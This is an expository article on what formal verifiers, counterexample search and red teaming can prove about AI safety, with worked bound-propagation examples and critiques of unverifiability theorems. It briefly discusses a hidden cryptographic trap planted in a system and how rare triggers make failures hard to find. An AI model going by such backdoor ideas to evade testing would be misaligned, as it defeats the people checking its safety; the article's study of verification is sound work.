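# Incomplete verifiers, counterexample search and red teaming: what each can show about the safety of an AI system

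## Safe, unsafe and unknown: the answers and their errors

To find out whether an AI system is safe, an engineer can try to prove that it behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set, or look for an input on which it misbehaves. Both approaches come from ordinary software and hardware engineering, where people have argued over proof and testing for more than fifty years. Researchers now apply both to neural networks, the trained mathematical functions inside image classifiers, aircraft controllers and chatbots.

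A proof of safety covers every input in the set, but the programs that look for proofs often stop without finding one. A search for failures can find a real one, which shows that the system is unsafe. If it finds none, the system may be safe or the search may have been too weak. The possible answers are therefore "safe", "unsafe" and "unknown", and how reliable each is depends on the method that produced it.

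### The question in its common form

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write the question as a single condition:

for every x in C, s(f(x)) > 0.

Here f is the network, x is an input and C is the set of inputs considered. The function s turns the network's output into a safety score, a number that is positive when the output is acceptable. Together, C and s make up a *specification*, the precise requirement that the score be positive for every input in C. A *counterexample* is an x in C with a score of zero or less, and one is enough to make the system unsafe.

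For an image classifier, C is usually the set of images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount ε in each pixel, and s is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. If s is positive everywhere in C, no such change can alter the classification.

"Safe" always means safe with respect to the specification, so its meaning depends heavily on how somebody chose the input set C. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of test problems called safeNLP, part of which concerns whether a chatbot discloses that it is not human. The designers of safeNLP took sentences, generated variations that keep the meaning, converted each variation into a point in a 30-dimensional space and drew the smallest box around the points. The network must classify every point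 in the box correctly. A certificate for that box does not cover a paraphrase whose point lands outside it, and the box probably contains many points that correspond to no sentence.

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that a system meets a specification on every input it covers. A *certificate* is the verifier's answer "safe", together with whatever proof or bound supports it. A *falsifier* is a program that searches for counterexamples and proves nothing when it finds none. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines falsification narrowly, as finding disturbances that make a system fail, and treats estimating the probability of failure as a separate task. Many tools combine a falsifier with a verifier. For example, NNV, from Vanderbilt University, first runs simulations to look for a counterexample and attempts a proof only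 if it finds none.

*Red teaming* means attempts by people or models to make a system misbehave, usually without a formal specification. For example, someone might try to coax a chatbot into giving instructions for a weapon. No one has defined C or s for this exercise, so a person or another model has to judge each output, and sometimes makes mistakes. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The evidence can include certificates, failed attacks and red-team findings.

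### A network small enough to check by hand

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses a toy network that shows how the answers can differ. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2. It computes a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and b = max(−x₁ − x₂, 0), and outputs y = −a − b. The output must stay above −5, so the safety score is y + 5.

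The network is safe. At least one of a and b is always zero, so y equals −|x₁ + x₂| and never falls below −4. A simple verifier can still fail to prove this if it passes ranges through the network one step at a time. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4, so a and b each lie between 0 and 4. Subtracting both gives a range for y of −8 to 0. No input produces −8, since a and b would both have to be 4, but the calculation ignores the connection between them. The guaranteed lower limit on the safety score is therefore −3, which is too low to prove safety, so the verifier returns "unknown" even though the network is safe.

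If the requirement is tightened so that y must stay above −3.9, the network violates it, but only where x₁ + x₂ is at least 3.9 or at most −3.9. Those inputs form two triangles in opposite corners of the square, which together cover 1/1,600 of its area. A falsifier that tries 1,000 random points misses both triangles about 54% of the time. One that follows the slope of y downhill reaches one of those corners within a few steps. The interval calculation again returns "unknown", as it did for the safe version.

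### Sound and complete

A verifier is *sound* if it never returns "safe" when the specification is violated. It is *complete* if it returns "safe" whenever the specification holds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) use the words this way in *No Soundness in the Real World*. An *incomplete verifier* returns "unknown" on some safe systems, as the interval calculation did on the toy network.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) defines completeness more strictly. A complete verifier must never return "unknown", and it must report a violation only when there is one. The weaker definition requires nothing of a verifier when the system is unsafe. The paper also adds termination, which requires the program to finish after a finite number of steps. A verifier that is sound, complete and terminating by the paper's definitions always gives the right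 answer.

Complete verifiers exist for some kinds of network, but verification is computationally hard and they can take very long. The developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, describe it as complete for networks built from ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero) "given enough time". Users rarely have enough time, and a complete verifier that reaches its time limit has to return "unknown", like any other verifier. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, allowed about two minutes for each problem in its best-known set, on collision-avoidance networks for aircraft. On the main track in 2025, PyRAT settled 2,092 problems and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575. Kaulen and colleagues count PyRAT on only fifteen of the sixteen problem sets, which may explain part of the gap.

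Neither property is much use alone. Bertrand Meyer observes in *Soundness and Completeness* that a checker can be sound by rejecting every case or complete by accepting every case. Szász and colleagues point out, less obviously, that an ordinary attack becomes a complete verifier if it returns "safe" whenever it finds no counterexample. A safe system has no counterexample to find, so the program returns "safe" on every safe system, which is all that completeness requires. It is unsound because it also returns "safe" on every unsafe system whose counterexamples it misses. On the toy network with the tighter requirement, the search through 1,000 random points would wrongly return "safe" more than half the time.

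Their one condition is that the search must run the deployed implementation of the network. In a different implementation, small differences in arithmetic could produce a failure that the deployed system does not have, and the program would then not report a safe system as "safe".

### Why a failed search is not a proof

Edsger Dijkstra gave the best-known statement of this limit in *Notes on Structured Programming*, published in book form in 1972. He wrote that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to ..." Bunel and colleagues quote a shorter version and cite a 1970 volume by Buxton and Randell for it.

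Quotations of Dijkstra's remark usually omit the argument leading to it. He considers a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years, even though one multiplication took only tens of microseconds. Testers can therefore try only a negligible fraction of the pairs, and may miss whole classes of critical cases.

Dijkstra adds that this holds as long as one treats the mechanism as a black box. One can avoid this limit by taking its internal structure into account, as neural network verifiers do when they work from the network's weights, layer by layer, instead of only feeding it inputs. Bunel and colleagues write that a verifier must establish that no counterexample can exist, "and not simply that none could be found".

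Testing can prove a function correct if it has finitely many possible inputs and every one is tried, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes. This rarely helps with neural networks because they usually have too many possible inputs. For a 28-by-28-pixel grayscale image, even a specification that only lets each pixel stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, far narrower than most people would want, covers 3⁷⁸⁴ images, roughly a 1 followed by 374 zeros.

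### When the words change places

The meanings of "sound" and "complete" are swapped between some fields. Smaragdakis's lecture slides on program analysis, *From Soundiness to Soundness*, trace this to what people take a tool's output to claim. An analysis is sound if whatever it claims is true. For a verifier, the claim is that the program has no errors, while for a bug finder it is that a particular error is real, so the slides describe a sound verifier as "a complete bug finder".

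A sound verifier can serve as a bug finder if every system it declines to certify counts as a reported bug. The verifier never certifies an unsafe system, so the reports include all the unsafe ones and the bug finder is complete. It may be unsound, because many of the reported systems may be safe. Conversely, an attack that reports only genuine counterexamples is a sound but incomplete bug finder. It becomes a complete but unsound verifier if its failure to find a counterexample is treated as an answer of "safe".

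Meyer gives an example from ordinary software, in which an analysis wrongly marks a piece of code as unable to run. In a style checker that warns programmers about such code, the mistake is a failure of completeness, because it produces a warning about something harmless. In a compiler that deletes such code, the mistake is a failure of soundness. The two terms are often confused, and a reader commenting on the copy at Meyer's website, *Soundness and completeness*, asked whether the article had its definitions reversed. Meyer replied with a short derivation showing that they match the usage in mathematical logic.

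Work on neural networks uses its own variants of these terms. Bunel and colleagues call an algorithm "unsound" if it can only show that some false properties are false, as a falsifier does, and "complete" if it reports all properties correctly, which includes soundness. The competition files use "sat" and "unsat", which can also mislead because the formula in each file describes a counterexample. "Unsat" therefore means that no counterexample exists and the specification holds, while "sat" means that the specification is violated.

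### Naming the errors

"False positive" and "false negative" are ambiguous in the same way. A false positive is a dangerous error if "positive" means that the system has the desired property, but a nuisance if it means that the tool found a violation. Meyer recommends using "missed violations" and "false alarms" instead.

For AI systems, it helps to divide missed violations into two kinds. A *false certificate* is the answer "safe" given for a system that violates the specification. A *missed violation*, in the narrower sense, is a search that fails to find a counterexample when one exists. The falsifier's output, "nothing found", is still true in that case, and the error occurs when someone records the system as "safe" because of it. A *false alarm* is a reported violation that is not a real one.

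| Method | If the system is safe | If the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete verifier | "safe" or "unknown"; "unsafe" on the strength of loose bounds is a false alarm | "unknown", or "unsafe" if it also finds a counterexample; "safe" is a false certificate, which soundness rules out |
| Complete verifier with a time limit | "safe", or "unknown" when time runs out | "unsafe", or "unknown" when time runs out; "safe" is a false certificate, which soundness rules out |
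| Falsifier | Nothing found; a reported counterexample is a false alarm, which rerunning the input should expose | A counterexample, or nothing found (a missed violation) |
| Red team | Nothing found, or a false alarm when the judge takes a harmless output for a harmful one | A genuine failure, or a missed violation, because nobody tried the right input or the judge overlooked the failure |

A verifier that is sound in theory can still issue false certificates because of programming bugs or floating-point rounding. For red teaming, the column headings are imprecise, because without a specification people can disagree about whether an output counts as a failure.

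### Two ways to misread "unknown"

Most projects eventually need a yes or a no, so someone has to decide how to record the unknowns. Recording them as "unsafe" keeps the verifier sound but produces false alarms. Liu and colleagues describe how this can happen inside a tool that computes a set guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce, and possibly more. If any of that set lies outside the permitted region, the tool reports a violation, although the part outside may contain no real output. On the toy network, a tool using the interval calculation would report a violation because of −8, which the network never produces.

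Recording unknowns as "safe" produces false certificates. Suppose a verifier runs on 1,000 specifications, of which 900 hold and 100 do not. It certifies 600 and leaves 400 unknown, so the unknowns are 300 safe cases and 100 unsafe ones. If an engineer recorded the unknowns as "unsafe", 300 of the 400 alarms would be false. Recording them as "safe" would instead give the project 1,000 supposed certificates, 100 of them wrong, and readers of the final list could not tell which 600 had been proved.

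A false certificate is usually a worse error than a false alarm, because it can lead people to use an unsafe system. Meyer agrees that missing errors does more damage in principle, but warns that in practice false alarms "kill an analyzer" because people stop reading the reports when most of them don't point to real errors. Reporting unknowns as "unsafe" also discards useful information. More computing time or a better method can turn an unknown into a certificate, but if there is a genuine counterexample, somebody has to change the system or the specification.

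The competitions set penalties for these errors. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer, deducts 150 for an incorrect one and gives 0 for "unknown". A tool that guesses instead of returning "unknown" therefore gains on average only if it is right more than 15 times in 16. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the corresponding contest for ordinary software, which has separate penalties for wrong proofs and false alarms. A wrong proof loses 32 points and a false alarm 16, while a correct proof earns 2 and a correctly reported violation 1. Both the penalty and the reward are twice as large for proofs, so a guess in either direction gains on average only if it is right more than 16 times in 17.

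When tools disagree, the VNN-COMP organisers, Kaulen and colleagues, require any tool that reports a violation to supply a counterexample, which they run through the network. This makes false alarms fairly easy to expose. A wrong "safe" answer is harder to catch, because the organisers generally do not know the true answer in advance, and the error can stand if no other tool finds a counterexample. In many of its categories, the software contest also requires a correct proof to come with a witness, a file of supporting evidence that a separate program must confirm.

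## What theory proves about certifying and refuting

One run of a system can confirm a counterexample but not a certificate, because a certificate covers every input in the specification. Two branches of theoretical computer science make this difference precise: complexity theory, which studies how long proofs and computations must be, and computability theory, which studies whether any procedure can solve a problem.

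### ReLU networks

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the length and the time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated quickly into it, so that a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. coNP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has such a proof.

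Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. If the constraints describe a violation, the problem is to decide whether a counterexample exists. A counterexample proves that the answer is yes, and it can be checked by running the network on it once.

To show that the problem is hard, they translated 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or negated variables with "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute "not x" as 1 − x and a clause as

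1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

Each clause's value is 1 if at least one of its three terms is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The sum over n clauses reaches n only when every clause holds, so a method that always finds a violating input when one exists would also solve every 3-SAT problem.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) describes and repairs two gaps in the proof. One is that the proof fails to restrict the network's inputs to 0 and 1. To exclude fractions, Katz and colleagues added units that compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a small ε, and required the result to be between 0 and ε. But x = ½ gives 0, which is allowed, and setting every input to ½ makes every clause equal 1 for any formula. Requiring exactly ε would close this gap, because only 0 and 1 produce it.

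The other gap was that a counterexample might need numbers too long to write down. Sälzer and Lange guess, for each ReLU, whether it passes its input through or outputs zero. Fixing those choices makes the network linear, so finding a counterexample becomes a linear program. Computers solve linear programs quickly, and any linear program with a solution has a short one. Every unsafe network therefore has a counterexample short enough to check.

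Deciding safety is the same problem with the answers swapped, so it is coNP-complete. Unless NP equals coNP, no proof system gives every safe network a short proof. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ, but nobody had proved it when this line of work began. The September 2026 revision of *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) still relied on unproved assumptions about hardness.

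Counterexamples and proofs of safety differ in how hard they are to check, but both can be hard to find. A method that always found existing counterexamples quickly would also show which networks are safe, because finding none would mean that none existed. Katz and colleagues ran their verifier on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs. Around one test point, it took 24 seconds to find an input within a distance of 0.05 that changed the network's decision, and 609 seconds to prove that no such input existed within 0.025. Around another point, a proof took 6 seconds for a distance of 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on-off combinations of 300 ReLUs, but the verifier did not have to try them all, because it could handle many ReLUs without considering their on and off cases separately.

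### Programs in general

An ordinary program may run forever, which makes certification even harder. Suppose a program must never print a certain word. A tester can run it for one step on the first input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, and so on. The tester will eventually find an input that makes the program print the word if one exists, but otherwise the search never ends.

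No procedure can confirm safety in every safe case. Given any program M, we can build a new program that runs M silently and prints the forbidden word if M stops. The new program is safe exactly when M runs forever. If a procedure could confirm every safe program, we could run it on the new program while also running M, and so learn whether M ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, but not to properties of the code itself, such as its length.

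Rice's theorem does not apply to a single pass through a fixed network with a limited input size, because the computation always finishes and a digital computer can represent only finitely many inputs. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that transformers, the networks inside most language models, can compute whatever a general program can. But the proof scales the attention scores with the logarithm of the input length and allows inputs of unlimited length, while deployed models have a maximum input length.

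### An unverifiability theorem for highly expressive systems

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies these ideas to a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite its own code. Gumbau Mezquita begins with Rice's theorem, which rules out a perfect verifier when inputs are unlimited, and then considers an objection, attributing it to Melo and colleagues (2025). The objection is that real hardware is finite, so one can exhaustively check any system that always halts.

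The reply uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. For any machine M, one can write a logical sentence describing a finite grid of time steps and memory cells on which M runs and then halts. This sentence is true in some finite structure if and only if M halts, so no procedure can confirm every sentence that is true in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that certifying a system across all finite hardware and environments is co-RE-complete. In a co-RE problem, a search eventually confirms every "no" but may run forever when the answer is "yes". The familiar asymmetry therefore still holds, and a tester who goes through finite environments one by one will eventually reach any violation.

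For one fixed environment the question is decidable, but in the worst case it is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no time limit. Gumbau Mezquita compares this with chess, which is finite but far too large to search completely, and concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast. One part of the theorem is stated too strongly. It rules out anything faster than exponential time by assuming that P differs from PSPACE, but that assumption rules out only polynomial time, and some running times lie between polynomial and exponential.

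Whether the reply defeats the objection depends on what a developer has to certify. A developer deploying one system on known hardware needs much less than a guarantee for every finite computer. Gumbau Mezquita answers that a self-modifying system may change into something the certification does not cover, and proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether its next modification will preserve safety. Gumbau Mezquita infers that lasting certification is possible only once a system's behaviour has stopped changing.

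The theorem rules out an algorithm that judges every self-modifying system correctly, but a particular system may still be provably safe. Suppose each modification adds 1 to the number a program outputs, and a program is safe if it always gives an answer and never answers 7. A program that outputs 6 is safe now but unsafe after one modification, so these modifications meet the theorem's conditions. A program that outputs 8 will go on to output 9, 10, 11 and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, but one line of arithmetic proves that it will always be safe.

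### An incompleteness result from Kolmogorov complexity

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) looks for a limit on verification that does not depend on computing time. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a piece of data x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Here x records a single interaction: an input, the system's output and the policy the output must satisfy. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy.

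Hasan proves that, for any sound proof system and all sufficiently large n, no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" has a proof. If one did, a program could search through all proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, then print the x in it. The program only has to describe the proof system and the number n, which takes far fewer than n symbols when n is large. It would therefore be a description of x shorter than n, which contradicts K(x) > n.

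The proof is correct, but it does not support the paper's further conclusion that no verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity. The obstacle, as Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974, is proving K(x) > n, which a safety verifier does not need to do. Suppose a record complies exactly when its first bit is 0. Half of all records of any length then comply, which satisfies the paper's assumption that compliant records are plentiful, and many of them exceed any given complexity. A verifier can still certify each one by reading a single bit. More generally, if a program can check whether a recorded interaction complies with the policy, running it on any compliant interaction proves that the interaction complies.

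### Transformers with very long counterexamples

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove a narrower and stronger result in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*. They study transformers that take inputs of any length and in which each position attends only to the position with the highest score, with a fixed rule for ties. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem solvable with an exponential amount of memory. If "accept" stands for a violation, this is the problem of deciding whether a counterexample exists.

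The proof builds a small transformer that checks a very long text. The text lists numbered cells in rows, and each row represents a computer's memory at one step. Attention lets the transformer look back from a cell to the most recent cell with the same number, which is the same memory location one step earlier. The transformer can then check that every step follows the rules. In this way, a transformer whose size grows only as a power of n can be built to accept only texts with at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols. For n = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols.

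One run would confirm such a counterexample in principle, but nobody could carry it out. Refuting therefore loses its practical advantage in this case, whereas a ReLU network with a fixed number of inputs always has a short counterexample if it has one at all. The difficulty doesn't depend on an unproved assumption, because theorists have shown that EXPSPACE is strictly larger than NP.

This construction does not apply to deployed models because their input length is limited. If the specification covers only inputs short enough for the model to process, any counterexample is also short enough to run. Bergsträßer and colleagues also show that the problem becomes easier, though still exponentially hard, for some transformers with different masking and tie-breaking rules. They suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot encode such large counters. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture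 Notes)* (2026) describes research on verifying transformers as sparse so far.

### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the most sweeping claim, that five independent mathematical results show that safe and highly capable AI is out of reach. The result on verification starts from a sound, standard argument. For any logical formula with m true-or-false variables, one can build a system that behaves safely on an input exactly when that input makes the formula true. The system is safe on all 2ᵐ inputs only if the formula is always true, and deciding that is coNP-complete.

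Yao then extends the result to systems that may fail occasionally, as long as the permitted failure rate is below 2⁻ᵐ. One bad input out of 2ᵐ exceeds that rate, so the tolerance permits no failures. Yao also applies the result to a tolerance of one in a billion and says that it covers any sufficiently complex system. But greater complexity takes a system out of the result's scope, because one in a billion is below 2⁻ᵐ only when m is 29 or less. Even in the largest such case, a computer can try all of the roughly 540 million inputs.

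According to another theorem, the safe settings of a network's weights have "measure zero", so a randomly chosen setting would never be safe. The proof assumes that a small change in the weights can always make a safe network unsafe. This is false for any network whose output stays inside the limit by some margin. The toy network from the previous section never outputs less than −4 when the limit is −5. If every weight changes by up to 5 percent, the output still never falls below −4.41, so a whole range of nearby settings is safe. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen policies (0.372 percent) met a failure limit of 1 percent, which is also evidence against the theorem. A further theorem is meant to extend the measure-zero result from perfect safety to any tolerance, but its proof treats the systems that meet a loose limit as a subset of those that meet a strict one, when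 the reverse is true.

The paper also describes a hidden trap based on cryptography and claims that detecting it would take exponential effort. The trap makes the system fail on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would miss it only about once in 1,000 attempts. A trap with a very rare trigger would be a much better example of a system that is hard to refute.

### What the worst-case results leave open

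*AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) surveys several of these theorems and cites Yao's coNP result without examining the rest of Yao's paper. Großmann describes the theorems as general worst-case results, which do not make every restricted system hard to verify, but still concludes that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment in open-ended use. The description is well supported, but whether the conclusion holds depends on how open-ended the use is and whether anyone can write the specification.

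Limiting the number of inputs and layers can make verification easier, but shrinking the input region is not enough by itself. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that verification stays coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output on any fixed region that has some volume. Limiting inputs and layers helps by limiting the number of pieces into which a ReLU network divides its input space. The network is linear on each piece, so a verifier can check them one at a time. With d inputs and k hidden layers of n units, the number of pieces grows no faster than n to the power kd. For two hidden layers of 100 units, that formula gives 10⁸ with two inputs and 10³¹³⁶ with 784. Froese, Grillo and colleagues show that, if 3-SAT takes exponential time, no method can do much better than this enumeration in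 the worst case.

The difficulty of a particular problem often depends on how many ReLUs can switch on or off within the region. If only 10 of 300 can, solving at most 1,024 linear programs settles the question, by the argument of Sälzer and Lange.

A developer can also design a system to be easy to verify. If a program's last step is a filter that replaces every forbidden output with a fixed harmless one, a short proof can show that the program never produces a forbidden output, however complicated the earlier steps are. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, which concerns procedures that must judge every program, including those not designed to be checked. Gumbau Mezquita regards such filters as sacrificing generality, speed or exactness. The developer must also define the forbidden outputs precisely enough for the filter to recognise them, which is possible for a speed limit but much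 harder for manipulation.

The remaining option is to give up completeness. None of these theorems rules out a fast, sound verifier that may return "unknown", as the interval calculation on the toy network did. They do not establish how often such a verifier must return "unknown" on networks people train in practice.

### When the form of the claim changes

The advantage of refuting over certifying belongs to claims about every input. Other claims that appear in safety arguments behave differently.

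| Claim | What one run can do |
|---|---|
| No input in the specification causes a violation | Refute it |
| The model can do X | Prove it |
| Harm occurs in fewer than one run in a million | Neither |
| The program always finishes | Neither, because a run that has not finished may still do so |
| In every state, some command stops the system | Neither, because refuting it means showing that every command fails in some state |

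One success is enough to show that a model can do something, provided it was not a lucky guess. Failures prove little, since a different prompt or more attempts might succeed. A developer who wants to show that a model cannot help build a weapon is therefore making a claim about every input, and faces the same difficulty as someone seeking a certificate.

A claim about a rate allows some failures. In the toy network with the tighter limit of −3.9, violations cover 1/1,600 of the square. Calculating this area proves that fewer than one random input in 1,000 violates the limit, and no single counterexample can refute that claim. For a system too complex for such a calculation, the evidence has to be statistical.

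Suppose the claim is that harm occurs in fewer than one run in a million. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, a million independent runs would all be harmless about 37 percent of the time. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about three million runs. A related result is Yao's theorem on rare disasters, by which the number of samples must be larger than one divided by the disaster's probability. Evidence against the claim is also a matter of degree. A system that satisfies the claim might well produce one harmful run in ten million, but a harmful run among the first ten would be very strong evidence against the claim, though not proof.

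These calculations assume that the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs the system receives in use. An attacker who finds one harmful prompt can send it repeatedly, so the failure rate measured on ordinary users does not bound the harm.

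## Certificates from bound propagation

Many fast verifiers look for a certificate by calculating a lower bound on the safety score, and return "safe" only if that bound is positive. *Bound propagation* obtains the bound by passing limits on the inputs through the network, layer by layer. It is the core technique of the verifier α,β-CROWN. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that α,β-CROWN came first again.

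A network with one input is enough to show how the main versions work:

y = 0.3 + ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from −1 to 1.

The specification requires y to be positive. With p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 0.5), the output is y = 0.3 + p − 2q. When x is below 0, both p and q are zero and y is 0.3. As x increases from 0, y rises to 0.8 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0.3 at x = 1. The true minimum is 0.3, so the network is safe.

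### Interval propagation

The simplest method is the interval calculation from the toy network, which gives every number in the network a range. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each range as a centre μ and a radius r. A linear layer with weights W and constants b turns these into

new centre = Wμ + b, new radius = |W|r,

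where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. A ReLU never decreases when its input rises, so applying it to the two ends of a range gives the ends of the new range. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In exact arithmetic, each step is sound because the new range contains every value the step can produce from the old ranges. Correct ranges at one layer therefore give correct ranges at the next, through to the output.

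In the example, p lies between 0 and 1. The input to the other ReLU, x − 0.5, lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so q lies between 0 and 0.5. The lower bound on y is 0.3 + 0 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.7, so the verifier returns "unknown". No input produces −0.7, because p is 0 only when x is at most 0, and q is 0.5 only when x is 1. The gap between the true minimum and the bound is the method's *slack*, here 1.0.

Gowal and colleagues make the bounds for classifiers somewhat tighter by merging the last linear layer with the specification. Suppose another label's score lies between 0 and 10 and the correct label's score is always 1 higher. Bounding the two scores separately gives ranges of 0 to 10 and 1 to 11, so the correct label could appear to lose by as much as 9. Subtracting the two formulas before calculating any range shows that the correct label always wins by 1.

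### Two lines around each ReLU

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN applies the same idea throughout the network, carrying formulas from layer to layer and turning them into numbers only at the end. Linear layers are easy to handle, but a ReLU is not linear, so CROWN encloses it between straight lines.

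Suppose that the input z to a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU always passes z through unchanged. If u is at most 0, it always returns zero. Either way it is linear over the range and adds no slack. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is *unstable*, and CROWN uses

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. Since the graph of a ReLU only bends upwards, it stays on or below that line within the range. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α. For any α from 0 to 1, αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative, so the line never rises above the ReLU and the lower bound is sound.

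The pair of lines is a *relaxation*, a simpler description that allows everything the ReLU can do and possibly more. Both ReLUs in the example are unstable. For p, the lower line is αx and the upper line is 0.5(x + 1). For q, the upper line is 0.25(x + 1).

### The backward pass

CROWN starts from the formula for the output and works back towards the inputs. To find a lower bound, it replaces every ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its lower line, and every ReLU that has a negative one with its upper line. Each replacement can only reduce the value of the formula, so the result is still a valid lower bound. CROWN then substitutes the expression for the preceding linear layer and collects the terms. This substitution is exact. CROWN repeats these steps until only the inputs are left.

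In the example, p has coefficient 1 and q has coefficient −2. Substituting the lower line for p and the upper line for q gives

y ≥ 0.3 + αx − 2 × 0.25(x + 1) = −0.2 + (α − 0.5)x.

A linear formula is lowest at one end of the range, so the bound is −0.2 − |α − 0.5|. The two x terms partly cancel, which cannot happen in interval propagation because it replaces p and q with numbers before combining them.

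The last step is just as easy with many inputs. If each input may differ from its starting value by at most ε, the lowest value of a linear formula is its value at the starting point minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) compares the backward pass with backpropagation, which calculates derivatives during training. Both go back through the network once and take a similar amount of computation, but CROWN carries linear bounds instead of derivatives.

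CROWN also needs the bounds l and u for every hidden ReLU. It finds them by treating the input to each ReLU as an output and running a backward pass from there, so the total work grows with the square of the number of layers. Zhang and colleagues still needed only about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. However, looseness in the bounds accumulates across layers. If the bounds at an early layer are too wide, more of the later ReLUs appear unstable, and the lines around them lie further apart.

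### Choosing the slopes

Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 if u is at least |l|, and to 0 otherwise. This choice minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. Combined with allowing the two lines to have different slopes, it improved certified distances by up to 26 percent over an earlier method, Fast-Lin.

The rule does not help in the example. For p, l is −1 and u is 1, so the rule picks a slope of 1 and the bound is −0.7. A slope of 0 also gives −0.7, the same as interval propagation. The area is αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2, which is 0.5 here for every α. The rule chooses the slope for each ReLU in isolation, so it can miss slopes that give a much better final bound.

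Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, choose the slopes by their effect on the final bound. They calculate how the bound changes with each α, move every α in the direction that raises the bound, and reset any that leaves the range from 0 to 1. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) calls this method α-CROWN. In the example, the bound −0.2 − |α − 0.5| rises as α falls from 1 and is highest at α = 0.5. The x terms then cancel, leaving a bound of −0.2, which is much better than −0.7 but still gives the answer "unknown".

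Every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the search for slopes can stop at any point without making the verifier unsound, though a poor search gives a looser bound.

### Zonotopes

A *zonotope* encloses a network's possible values in the set of points reached by starting at a central point and adding a fixed list of directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) explain in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that this suits neural networks because a linear layer turns one zonotope exactly into another, and because shared directions preserve the connection between values that depend on the same input.

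An unstable ReLU again needs an approximation. By the standard formula, which Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) set out in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, the zonotope encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l) and adds a new direction to cover the space between them. For the example network this gives

y = 0.425 + 0.25e₁ − 0.375e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ each lie between −1 and 1. The input x has cancelled out, and y lies between −0.2 and 1.05. The lower bound matches that of α-CROWN because the zonotope's fixed slope for p happens to be 0.5, the best one. On other networks the fixed slope may be a poor choice.

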